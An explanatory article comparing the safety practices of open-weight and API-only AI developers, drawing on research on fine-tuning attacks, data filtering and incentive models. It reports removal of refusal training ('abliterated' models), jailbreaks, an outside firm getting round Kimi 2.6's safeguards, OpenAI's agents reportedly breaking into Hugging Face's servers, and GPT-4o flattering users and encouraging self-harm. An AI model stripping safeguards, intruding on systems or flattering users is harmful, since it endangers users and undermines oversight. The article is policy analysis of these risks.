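# Do developers who release open model weights apply weaker safety standards than API-only developers?

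## What is being compared: open weights, API access and safety standards

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. An API-only model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one that outsiders can use only through a service that the developer or its partner controls. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) Before a release, developers of both kinds test the model for dangerous abilities, remove some material from its training data and train it to refuse harmful requests. AI policy researchers disagree about whether developers who release the weights do less of this safety work.

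Part of the suspicion that open-weight developers apply weaker safety standards comes from the economic idea of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. In originate-to-distribute lending, for example, a bank makes loans to sell them, so the buyers bear the defaults. Some studies found that lenders screened borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans. Similarly, a developer that publishes weights passes the model on to people it does not supervise, and much of any later harm falls on others.

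### From closed to open

Weights are the numbers that a model uses to turn an input into an output. They are set by training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone who has them can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples they choose.

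Between secrecy and full openness there are several steps. Bengio and colleagues list seven, with examples for most of them:

- fully closed: no outsider can use the model (Google's Flamingo)
- hosted access: people can use it only through a particular application (Midjourney v7)
- API access: outside programs can send it requests (Anthropic's Claude 4)
- API access with fine-tuning: customers can also adapt the model through the developer's service (OpenAI's GPT-5)
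- open weights: anyone can download the model and run it (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1)
- weights, training data and code, with limits on use (BigScience's BLOOM)
- weights, training data and code, with no limits on use

The last three count as open-weight. Few such models are open source, although many people call them all that. Meta's Llama licences restrict what users may do, and Meta publishes the code for running the models but not the code for training them.

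The step from API access to downloadable weights matters more than the other steps because it limits what the developer can do afterwards. A developer that offers a model through an API can update its filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Once people hold the weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies. API access with fine-tuning is the closest to releasing the weights. Several experiments that showed how retraining weakens a model's safeguards used closed developers' fine-tuning services (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). But the operator of such a service, unlike a developer that has released its weights, can inspect the customer's data and refuse the job.

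A developer can also move along the scale over time through a staged release, giving the model first to a small group of testers, then to a larger one, and publishing the weights last. It can run the model as a hosted service for some months, see what people try to do with it, and strengthen the safeguards before releasing the weights. Other proposals would keep part of the model on the developer's servers while users run the rest, or tie the model to particular secure hardware. Casper and colleagues treat these as possible steps toward an open release but doubt that they are practical yet for large models.

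Many developers both publish model weights and sell access to hosted models. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5, and in August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019. Google offers its Gemini models as a service and publishes the weights of the Gemma family. Firms best known for open weights often sell a hosted service too, with filters and user accounts. Because of this overlap, it is risky to compare "open companies" with "closed companies". Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also become especially important suppliers of open-weight models, so a gap in safety standards between the groups could be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from differences in the firms' country, size or age rather than from the decision to release weights.

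### Which safeguards the developer keeps

No single safeguard for AI models works reliably, so developers combine several. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts technical safeguards into three layers: training, protections added when the model is made into a product, and monitoring afterwards. Publishing the weights removes most of the second and third layers. The table lists seven common safeguards in roughly the order developers apply them.

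| Safeguard | What the developer does | After an API-only release | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous material before training | Keeps it | Keeps it, though others can teach the model what is missing |
| Safety training | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests | Keeps it and can improve it | Ships it with the weights; users can undo it |
| Pre-release testing | Looks for dangerous abilities | Can act on new findings at any time | Can act on findings only before release |
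| Input and output filters | Runs separate programs that block harmful requests and answers | Keeps them | Keeps them only on its own hosted service |
| Account monitoring | Checks who the users are, looks for misuse, closes accounts | Keeps it | Keeps it only on its own hosted service |
| Patching | Replaces a faulty model with a corrected one | Keeps it; the fix reaches every user | Can publish a new version; users may stay with the old one |
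| Withdrawal | Ends access to the model | Keeps it | Loses it |

Open-weight and API-only developers also ought to test different things. People use an API-only model with its safeguards in place, so its developer can test roughly the system they will use. Some users of an open-weight model will run an altered copy, and the developer can learn little about that copy by testing the original. The developer can address this with an adversarial fine-tuning test, in which it retrains its own model before release as a misuser might and measures how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss.

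Open-weight models can still be used with safety filters. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have each published companion models (Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and NemoGuard) that check requests or answers, and a business that builds a product on open weights may well run one. But a person who wants a harmful answer will leave the filter off, and nobody is in a position to notice. Because whoever runs the model decides whether to use a filter, the safety of an open-weight model depends partly on the care taken by companies that did not make it.

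OpenAI's releases illustrate the last two rows. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then an API-only model, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, and users could no longer access the faulty one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most people get open-weight models, can take a model down. This stops casual users, but determined ones will find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

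The measures in the API-only column don't always work. In tests of models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers using prompt injections (inputs written to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts, according to figures in Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update. Everything in the column also depends on the weights staying secret. A thief who copied them would in effect have an open-weight model, and probably a more capable one than those released openly. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025, but judged that current security might not stop the most sophisticated attackers.

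Open release also lets many more researchers examine the model, a benefit the table leaves out. They may find flaws that the developer missed. The developer can use their findings in its next model, but it cannot force the correction on people who already have the old one.

### How long the remaining safeguards last

Data filtering and safety training are safeguards built into the weights that people download. Such a safeguard is durable if it still works after people modify the weights.

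*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training failed to persist under tampering in all 21 open-weight models tested, including versions that researchers had specially hardened. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it adapts the model to its own documents. A likely reason is that safety training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so later training can bring that knowledge out.

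Researchers have tried to fix this in two ways, and neither has worked well. "Unlearning" methods try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, and tamper-resistant training tries to make the safeguards hard to remove. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2025 update that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and they call the technical protections for open-weight models "immature". Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed other teams' attempts to break these methods and put the best confirmed result at only several hundred steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text. Their figure deserves more trust, since inventors tend to test the attacks they had in mind. Methods that hold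 out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Filtering the training data has worked better, at least for some kinds of danger. The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models saw all the data, while the team removed documents related to biological threats before training others. A search for suspicious terms cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents without further review, and in one version of the filter a small language model then judged the rest. Filtering took less than one per cent as much computing power as training.

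To test the models for dangerous biology knowledge, the team used a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless proxy. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on this set, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing, so the team also used stricter versions that left out questions other models could answer from the choices alone. On the hardest version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their other abilities did not suffer. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could.

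O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A filtered model could still answer the questions if given the relevant text, for example by a search tool. The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need to do harm. Ten thousand steps is also not many in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. The team suspects that good data would be harder to obtain. The benchmark they used and its text collections cost over $200,000 to make.

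*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a newer experiment, reports a much lower figure for filtering. It used models of up to about one billion parameters, with medical knowledge as the stand-in. After filtering alone, the largest model needed training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered one. When Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model against medical text at intervals throughout its original training, it needed about 2.1 million.

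The figures of 300 million and 0.1 million tokens are not directly comparable, because the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about biology. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted the next word of medical papers, and a model may improve at that quickly by picking up vocabulary and style. The studies also differed in subject, filter and model size. A single figure for the durability of filtering therefore cannot be assumed to hold everywhere.

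Filtering training data seems to work when the danger lies in precise knowledge from a whole field of science, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents. It has not worked well for simple tendencies such as abusive language or willingness to go along with a harmful request, since neither requires special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that it has failed for some narrower scientific topics, and that nobody yet knows how well it would work in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Even so, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, judge filtering the safer option while the alternatives remain so weak. They also suggest giving the general public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. This arrangement suits a closed developer, but an open-weight developer could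 not achieve it by publishing both models, since anyone could download the unfiltered one.

### Three meanings of a weaker standard

When critics write that open-weight developers have weaker safety standards, they may mean any of three things.

Weaker safety standards may mean less safety effort, which is the work a developer does to find and reduce a model's dangers, such as testing, data filtering, safety training and outside review. The theory of moral hazard predicts that this effort falls when others bear the losses.

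"Weaker safety standards" may mean less published evidence of effort. Outsiders usually have only this evidence to judge by, and it is imperfect. Casper and colleagues searched the technical reports of widely used open-weight models for several safeguards, and warned that a safeguard's absence from a report does not show that the developer did nothing. Closed developers also leave gaps. In a 2025 study, O'Brien and colleagues found public statements about data filtering from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

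"Weaker safety standards" may also mean more remaining risk, which is the expected harm left after all safeguards, whoever applies them. Remaining risk depends on safety effort, but also on how capable the model is, who gets access to it and which safeguards still work once they have it. Policy debates often use a related measure, marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. A release can have a low marginal risk because similar models are already available, but Bengio and colleagues caution that many small increases can add up to a large one.

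A developer can do more safety work than another and still leave more risk, as an invented example shows. Two developers have equally capable models, and 100 people try to misuse each. Developer A sells access through an API. It puts ten person-months into testing and safety training, and ten more into running filters and monitoring accounts. These measures stop 95 of the 100 people, and the other 5 succeed. Developer B publishes its weights after thirty person-months of work, which includes data filtering, adversarial fine-tuning tests and outside review. Because of the data filtering, the model is useless to 60 of the 100. Of the other 40, half give up when the model refuses, and half remove the refusals and succeed. B has done 50% more work than A, but 20 people misuse its model, compared with 5 for A.

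Without B's data filtering, 50 people would have succeeded instead of 20. But someone who looked only at the 20 and the 5 would wrongly conclude that B was the careless one. It is just as easy to mistake a careless developer for a diligent one. A developer who publishes a small model with no dangerous abilities can skip most of the tests and still leave hardly any risk, so its good record would not be evidence of diligence.

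The choice of meaning matters because governments are considering whether to test open-weight models more strictly than others or exempt them from some rules. If a regulator required equal effort from A and B, B's model would still be more dangerous. If it required equal remaining risk, B would have to do much more before release, and with a capable enough model it might fail to meet the requirement no matter how much work it did.

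## The view that giving away the weights weakens safety effort

On this view, a developer that publishes its weights does less safety work because it gains less from it. The developer bears less of the harm users later cause, hears less about that harm, and knows that users can remove many of its safeguards.

Suppose a firm builds a medical chatbot on another company's model, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. If the firm rents the model through an API, it can cancel the contract, and the developer loses a customer. If the firm downloaded the weights for free, the developer has no income from that firm to lose. An API-only developer may also have records of the requests and answers, which help others trace the harm back to the developer, whereas there may be no records when someone runs an altered copy on a private computer.

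An API-only developer doesn't bear all of the harm either. Much of it falls on people who never bought anything from the developer, and a very large loss would exceed what the company could pay, leaving the victims to bear the rest. An article in Lawfare argues that no AI firm on its own is likely to be able to cover a catastrophe the size of Hurricane Katrina, which caused $125 billion of damage.

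An API-only developer also learns more after release. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that might encourage vulnerable people to kill themselves. Any developer can test for this before release and train the model to behave better. But the best ways to elicit dangerous behaviour may become clear only once many people are using the model, and by then an open-weight developer can't monitor or correct the copies. By contrast, when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

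Outsiders can still report safety problems to an open-weight developer. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting round the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and reported its findings to Moonshot. Mindgard had received no reply when CBS News reported the case, although Moonshot may have acted on the warning without answering it. Such reports depend on someone choosing to look for problems and tell the developer, which people who misuse the model won't do.

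The third reason is that safety work may not last. A Hugging Face search for "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals someone has removed, returns more than 8,000 models. A developer that expects this to happen to its own model has less reason to pay for careful refusal training.

### The argument as a small model

A simple model shows how these incentives combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

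A developer chooses a level of safety effort, e, between 0 (none) and 1 (everything it could do). Effort costs 50e², so doubling the effort makes it four times as expensive. This reflects the idea that a developer takes the cheap and easy measures first. With no effort at all, the expected harm is 100. Effort reduces it to 100(1 − de), where d is the fraction of the safety work that survives once people have the model. The developer bears a share s of the harm, which is its retained exposure. Its total cost is therefore:

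50e² + 100s(1 − de)

A little more effort adds to the first term at a rate of 100e and reduces the second at a rate of 100sd. The developer keeps adding effort until the two rates are equal, so its best choice is:

e = sd

The table applies this to three cases.

| Case | Share of harm borne (s) | Work that survives (d) | Effort chosen (e) | Spending on safety | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
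| API-only | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 18 | 40 |
| Open weights, safeguards last | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 75 |
| Open weights, half the work is lost | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 93.75 |

The API-only case and the open-weight case with lasting safeguards differ only in the developer's exposure, so the fall in effort from 0.6 to 0.25 is pure moral hazard. When half of the work is also lost, effort falls by half from 0.25.

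Expected harm is a poor measure of effort here, as it was for developers A and B. Even if the developer in the last row made an effort of 0.6, the expected harm would be 70, because half of its work would be wasted.

Reducing effort can also be reasonable rather than careless. A developer that bore all the harm itself (s = 1) would choose e = d. With an API, it would make the maximum effort, so the API-only developer in the table, at 0.6, also does too little. With open weights and half the work lost, it would choose 0.5, and it would be right to do less than the maximum because some of the work would achieve nothing.

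The equation leaves out what developers learn from incidents. One way to include it is to assume that effort costs more for a developer that cannot see how people use its model. If every level of effort cost 25% more, the open-weight developer whose safeguards last would choose an effort level of 0.2 instead of 0.25.

The result depends heavily on s, and the claim that s is lower for open weights is an assumption about customers, courts and reputations that does not follow from the algebra. The potential harm is also set at 100 in every row, although many critics of open weights believe that open release increases it. If it rose to 240, the open-weight developer with lasting safeguards would choose 0.6, the same as the API-only developer. So the more dangerous critics think open release is, the larger the fall in exposure they have to claim to conclude that open-weight developers put less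 effort into safety.

Effort may not always rise with exposure, either. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of being sued can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, since the findings could be used against them in court. If he is right, a developer with a larger s might add more safeguards but test its model less, and so know less about it.

### Removable and durable safeguards

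Using a single value of d ignores large differences between safeguards. Users can easily undo refusal training, while O'Brien and colleagues found that data filtering withstood substantial retraining. Suppose that 10% of the work on refusals and 90% of the work on filtering survives, and that each kind of work has separate costs and prevents a separate 100 units of harm. An open-weight developer with s = 0.25 would then choose an effort of 0.025 on refusals and 0.225 on filtering. An API-only developer with s = 0.6, whose work all survives, would choose 0.6 for both.

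The fear that users will strip out safeguards therefore gives developers a reason to neglect refusals, but little reason to neglect data filtering. If filtering can prevent some of the same harm, the developer even has a reason to move staff and money from refusals to filtering. The low figure for filtering comes almost entirely from the developer's small share of the harm. The two explanations therefore predict different patterns of neglect. Open-weight developers that filter their data as carefully as others do but put little work into refusals are probably responding to how easily users can remove refusals. If they neglect both, their small share of the harm is the more likely explanation, unless they have less money or experience.

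The value of d also depends on who is using the model. It is close to 1 for the customers of a business that runs the model unmodified, because the refusals stay in place, and close to 0 for someone who sets out to remove them. So an open-weight developer may have good reason to train its model not to insult customers, but much less reason to train it not to help a determined attacker.

A further problem is who should pay to develop durable safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges policymakers and industry leaders to invest in safety built into the weights, with a central role for public and philanthropic funders in the research. The small model supports a role for outside funding, because a developer with s = 0.25 counts only a quarter of the harm that a better method would prevent, and a method that works for one developer can protect the users of many others.

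### What economists have modelled

Several formal studies examine how a developer behaves when other firms adapt its model. They come closest to addressing the incentive claim, but mostly cover developers that get paid.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) began this line of research. In its model, a developer and an adapter first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then builds a general-purpose product, and the adapter improves it for a particular use. Adapters fall into three groups: some invest in the product, some sell it without improving it, and some stay out. The paper is about performance and does not deal with safety.

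The same three researchers added safety in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In their simplest version, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue r. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue and pays c₀β₀² to bring the model to safety level β₀. Without regulation, the developer's best choice is β₀ = δr/(2c₀), so the safety level it chooses is proportional to its share of the revenue, much as e is proportional to s above. A developer that gives its weights away has δ = 0, and the formula then predicts no investment in safety. The paper covers adapted models in general and does not draw this conclusion about open weights. The formula also leaves out every other reason a developer might have to care about safety.

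Their main finding is that a weak safety rule for adapters alone can make products less safe. For example, suppose the developer and the adapter split revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 4 in revenue, and each firm pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, so the product reaches 2. Suppose a regulator then requires the adapter to deliver a product with at least 1.9 units of safety. If the developer adds nothing, the adapter has to supply all 1.9. It still goes ahead, because its half of the revenue is 3.8 and its cost is 3.61. The developer does add nothing, because that saves it a cost of 1 and loses it only 0.2 in revenue. The product ends up at 1.9 instead of 2.

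In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to food safety. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient and required nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers could relax their own checks. He and his colleagues find that suitable requirements on both firms can work much better, because each can invest knowing that the other must too. But the backfiring effect is a weak argument against open weights in particular. It depends on the developer investing in safety for the sake of its revenue, and a developer with no share of the revenue has no such investment to cut, so the danger is greater for paid access, including API-only models.

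*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that sells access to several competing firms. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such advice harms the agencies but not the developer, which can nevertheless charge more for a safer model. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

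The developer may invest too little in safety because the fees give it only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. In one case, the agencies pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves. If the developer captures half of the gain, and its general safety data carries over moderately well to the agencies' tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in the model), it collects about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry as a whole. The agencies would gain by paying it to do more, but they don't because each bargains separately.

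Tsoy leaves open weights to future work, but his equations may apply to them. In those equations, a developer with no bargaining power can charge only enough to cover the cost of running its model, so it makes no profit from safety and its extra safety investment falls to zero. A developer that gives its weights away is in much the same position.

The finished products need not be less safe, though. In Tsoy's model, the agencies do more safety training when the developer does less, and they make up the whole difference wherever they were already doing some. But every agency then pays for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. The agencies make up the difference only because accidents cost them money, and a person who downloads a model to misuse it has no such incentive. Tsoy limits his analysis to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, which worry critics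 of open weights most.

He also finds no backfiring effect: in his model, a safety rule for downstream firms never reduces the developer's investment. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and competition. Both models are reasonable, but they give different results on whether a developer would cut its effort, so neither is enough to show what real developers do.

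Other economic work deals with openness directly but barely addresses safety effort. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, examine how legal exemptions for open-source models affect what developers release and how much fine-tuning others then do. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines a developer that sets both its fee and its degree of openness, knowing that openness makes its model cheaper to adapt but may help customers switch to a rival. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) weighs the benefits and harms of publishing a model that already exists, so it does not cover the effort that went into building the model safely. The formal case that open release weakens safety effort therefore rests mostly on extending economic models of paid access to AI models that are free.

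Two other works discuss incentives without making the full claim. Casper and colleagues write that current conditions may give developers little incentive to be open about how they manage the risks of open-weight models. This concerns what developers publish about their safety work rather than how much effort they put into it. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) criticises an unstated assumption that the "open source" label protects a developer from legal liability. If developers share that assumption, they will act as if s were low, whatever a court might later decide.

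### Critics who make a different claim

Many critics of open release argue that it leaves more risk, which is a separate question from whether developers put in less effort. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out this position early in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They point out that the developer loses control of the model, and that people who exploit a flaw have every reason to refuse the corrected version. Both problems would arise however careful the developer was. Seger and colleagues do warn that developers may not adopt risk assessments voluntarily, but they are referring to AI developers in general.

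Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel come closer to criticising effort in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They complain that each developer decides for itself whether a model is safe to publish, without a shared standard, and they call on open-weight developers to commit as much to safety as to releasing models. They don't argue that publishing the weights weakens that commitment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is probably the best-known critic. In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July Amodei replied in a post on the company's website, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. But he argued that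 open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, because it is hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and impossible to withdraw them.

Anthropic's post does not say that open-weight developers work less hard on safety. Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thinks whether they publish the weights is irrelevant to that danger. He proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to guard against misuse. He wants the tests to show whether open models are more dangerous, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio, another AI company, that might make open models safer.

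Amodei has a commercial interest here, since stricter scrutiny of open-weight models could help companies that sell access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false, and the loss of control he describes is not in serious dispute. He and the letter's signatories disagree about what follows from it. The signatories say that open models help people find and fix weaknesses and strengthen defenders. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more, especially in biology, where he fears that an attacker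 could act quickly while a defence took years.

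## The views that open release raises care, or that the developer matters more

A developer cannot take a model back after publishing its weights, so it has good reason to test the model thoroughly first. Zhang argues that this makes everything the developer does before release more important. An API-only developer can tolerate more mistakes because it can correct the model while people are using it, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. If this view is right, open-weight developers do more safety work before release than API-only developers.

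Another view is that the method of release hardly matters. Open-weight developers may do less safety work on average, but on this view that is only because many of them have less money, fewer staff or less capable models. The same firms would do no more if they kept their weights private.

### One chance to get it right

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what the extra care would involve. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Tse and colleagues would judge an API-only model by what it can do with its safeguards running, and an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-funded team could make from it. An ability that is acceptable in an API-only model could therefore be a reason not to publish that model's weights.

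They also consider an adversarial fine-tuning test necessary before open release, and they want auditors to have full access to the weights. If the developer changes the training data, the tools the model can use or the method of release, it should repeat the affected tests. For models of intermediate risk, they recommend a staged release or access for approved users only.

Z.ai helped write these recommendations, so at least one open-weight developer accepts that open release calls for more work beforehand. But developers may not take the extra care that open release requires. Zhang points out that competition between firms and between countries discourages any one developer from holding a model back. Holding a model back also requires more confidence in the test results than existing methods can give.

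*Sell First, Fix Later* models a similar choice in ordinary software, where a firm decides how early to release a product that still has bugs. Developing a patch costs the same however many customers install it, so a firm with a larger market has more reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later. Compared with a monopolist that sells physical goods, a software monopolist releases a buggier product but invests more in support afterwards.

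*Patching the Cloud* is closer to the AI case because it compares software that customers run themselves with software that the vendor runs for them online. In its model, the online vendor does best by releasing earlier and with more defects, and by fixing a smaller proportion of them, even though it bears more of the cost of defects. Moral hazard alone would suggest that it releases a better product.

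These results are theoretical, and they concern vendors that sell their products and can patch them, unlike a developer that gives its weights away. The comparison may also imply too much. In *Patching the Cloud*, the online product has more defects than the customer-run one even after patching. If that held for AI, API-only models would be less safe than open-weight ones even after all corrections, which is a much stronger claim than that their developers do less before release.

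### Adding later correction to the small model

In the previous section's small model of incentives, the API-only developer cannot reduce harm after release. The same is true in Tsoy's model, where the provider chooses its safety investment once, at the start. In practice, an API-only developer can patch or withdraw a model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide after a US export-control order, The Next Web reported.

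Suppose these measures remove a fraction r of the harm that would otherwise follow release. All of the API-only developer's earlier work survives, so its total cost is:

50e² + 100s(1 − r)(1 − e)

A little more effort before release still adds to the first term at a rate of 100e. But it now saves the developer only 100s(1 − r), because later corrections would have removed the rest of the harm anyway. The developer's best choice is therefore:

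e = s(1 − r)

With s = 0.6 and r = 0.7, this gives an effort of 0.18, which reduces the harm from 100 to 82. Later corrections remove 70% of the 82, leaving 24.6. The table compares this result with the earlier cases.

| Case | Effort before release | Spending before release | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-only, no later correction | 0.6 | 18 | 40 |
| API-only, 70% of harm removed later | 0.18 | 1.6 | 24.6 |
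| Open weights, safeguards last | 0.25 | 3.1 | 75 |
| Open weights, half the work is lost | 0.125 | 0.8 | 93.75 |

The API-only developer that can correct its model now makes less effort before release than the open-weight developer whose safeguards last, but it leaves about a third as much expected harm, 24.6. Even if the API-only developer made no effort before release, the expected harm would be 30. To match 24.6, the open-weight developer would have to raise its effort from 0.25 to about 0.75. If half of its work were lost, it could not reach that level, because even maximum effort would leave an expected harm of 50.

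A developer makes the same calculation when deciding whether to run a test. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a test that costs the equivalent of 20 units would reveal it in time to fix it. The open-weight developer bears a quarter of the harm, so it expects the test to save it 25 units and runs it. The API-only developer could prevent 700 of the 1,000 units after release and bears 60% of the remaining 300, so it expects to save only 18 units and skips the test.

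These results depend on r, and 0.7 is an invented figure. The API-only developer makes less effort than the open-weight developer with lasting safeguards only if r is above about 0.58, and less than the one that loses half of its work only if r is above about 0.79. The value of r must also differ between dangers. If a model flatters its users, the developer can correct it after a few weeks and still prevent most of the harm. If someone has already obtained usable instructions for making a pathogen, closing their account prevents much less of the harm. The argument that API-only developers can test less and patch later is therefore weakest for the most serious dangers.

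The equation leaves out the cost of later correction. Being able to remove 70% of the harm cuts the API-only developer's total cost from 42 to 16.4, so it would pay up to 25.6 for that ability. If monitoring and patching cost 10, it would spend 11.6 on safety in total, nearly four times as much as the open-weight developer with lasting safeguards. API-only developers may therefore do more safety work overall, even if they do less before release.

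In this version of the model, the open-weight developer's effort is still 0.25. It is higher than the API-only developer's effort only because the API-only developer has reduced its own.

### Outside inspection

Publishing the weights also lets outsiders check the developer's work. They can retrain the model, study its internals and attack it with the same tools a misuser would have. A developer that expects this may test more carefully to avoid embarrassment. In the small model, expected inspection would raise s, the developer's share of the harm.

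The industry letter that Anthropic did not sign is the best-known recent case for openness. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the text, dated 24 July 2026. The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

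The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They compare open weights to open-source software, where many people can look for flaws and fix them, and warn that a few closed providers would become single points of failure.

They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. In a recent case reported by CBS News, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on Anthropic's models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models for some of the work.

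These are mostly arguments about remaining risk. The signatories claim that a large community can make open models safer, which could be true even if the original developers did very little. A developer that expects volunteers to find the flaws might even do less itself. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open weights, since they sell the chips or computing services that people use to run them.

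Some evidence from software suggests that publicity makes companies act. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) summarises research by Arora and colleagues, who found that disclosing a vulnerability speeds up the patch and that open-source vendors release patches faster. But these findings concern repairs after release. Model weights are also harder to inspect than source code, because people can read code line by line but must run experiments to learn much from a model's billions of numbers.

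Open-weight developers do not always welcome outside inspection either. Casper and colleagues write that some major ones do not consistently offer a legal "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against researchers who test a model's safeguards in good faith. Some impose legal or technical obstacles to such tests. A developer that relied on outside inspection to keep its models safe would have little reason to discourage it.

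### Differences between the developers

A gap in safety testing could arise even if the method of release had no effect. Suppose that large firms run eight safety tests before a release and small firms run three, whether or not they publish the weights. Suppose also that eight of ten API-only developers are large, compared with two of ten open-weight developers. The API-only developers would then run seven tests on average and the open-weight developers four. Comparing only firms of similar size would remove the gap.

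*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes openly released models as often less safe than closed ones, and frequently research artefacts rather than systems ready for public use. A university group that publishes a model for other researchers may do little safety training, and might do no more if it offered the same model through an API.

A different kind of explanation is that responsibility for the safety of open models is unclear. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), developers and users usually treat closed models as products that ought to be safe, but have no established norms about who is responsible for making open ones safe. Because this gap comes from the release itself, it supports the claim that releasing the weights weakens safety effort.

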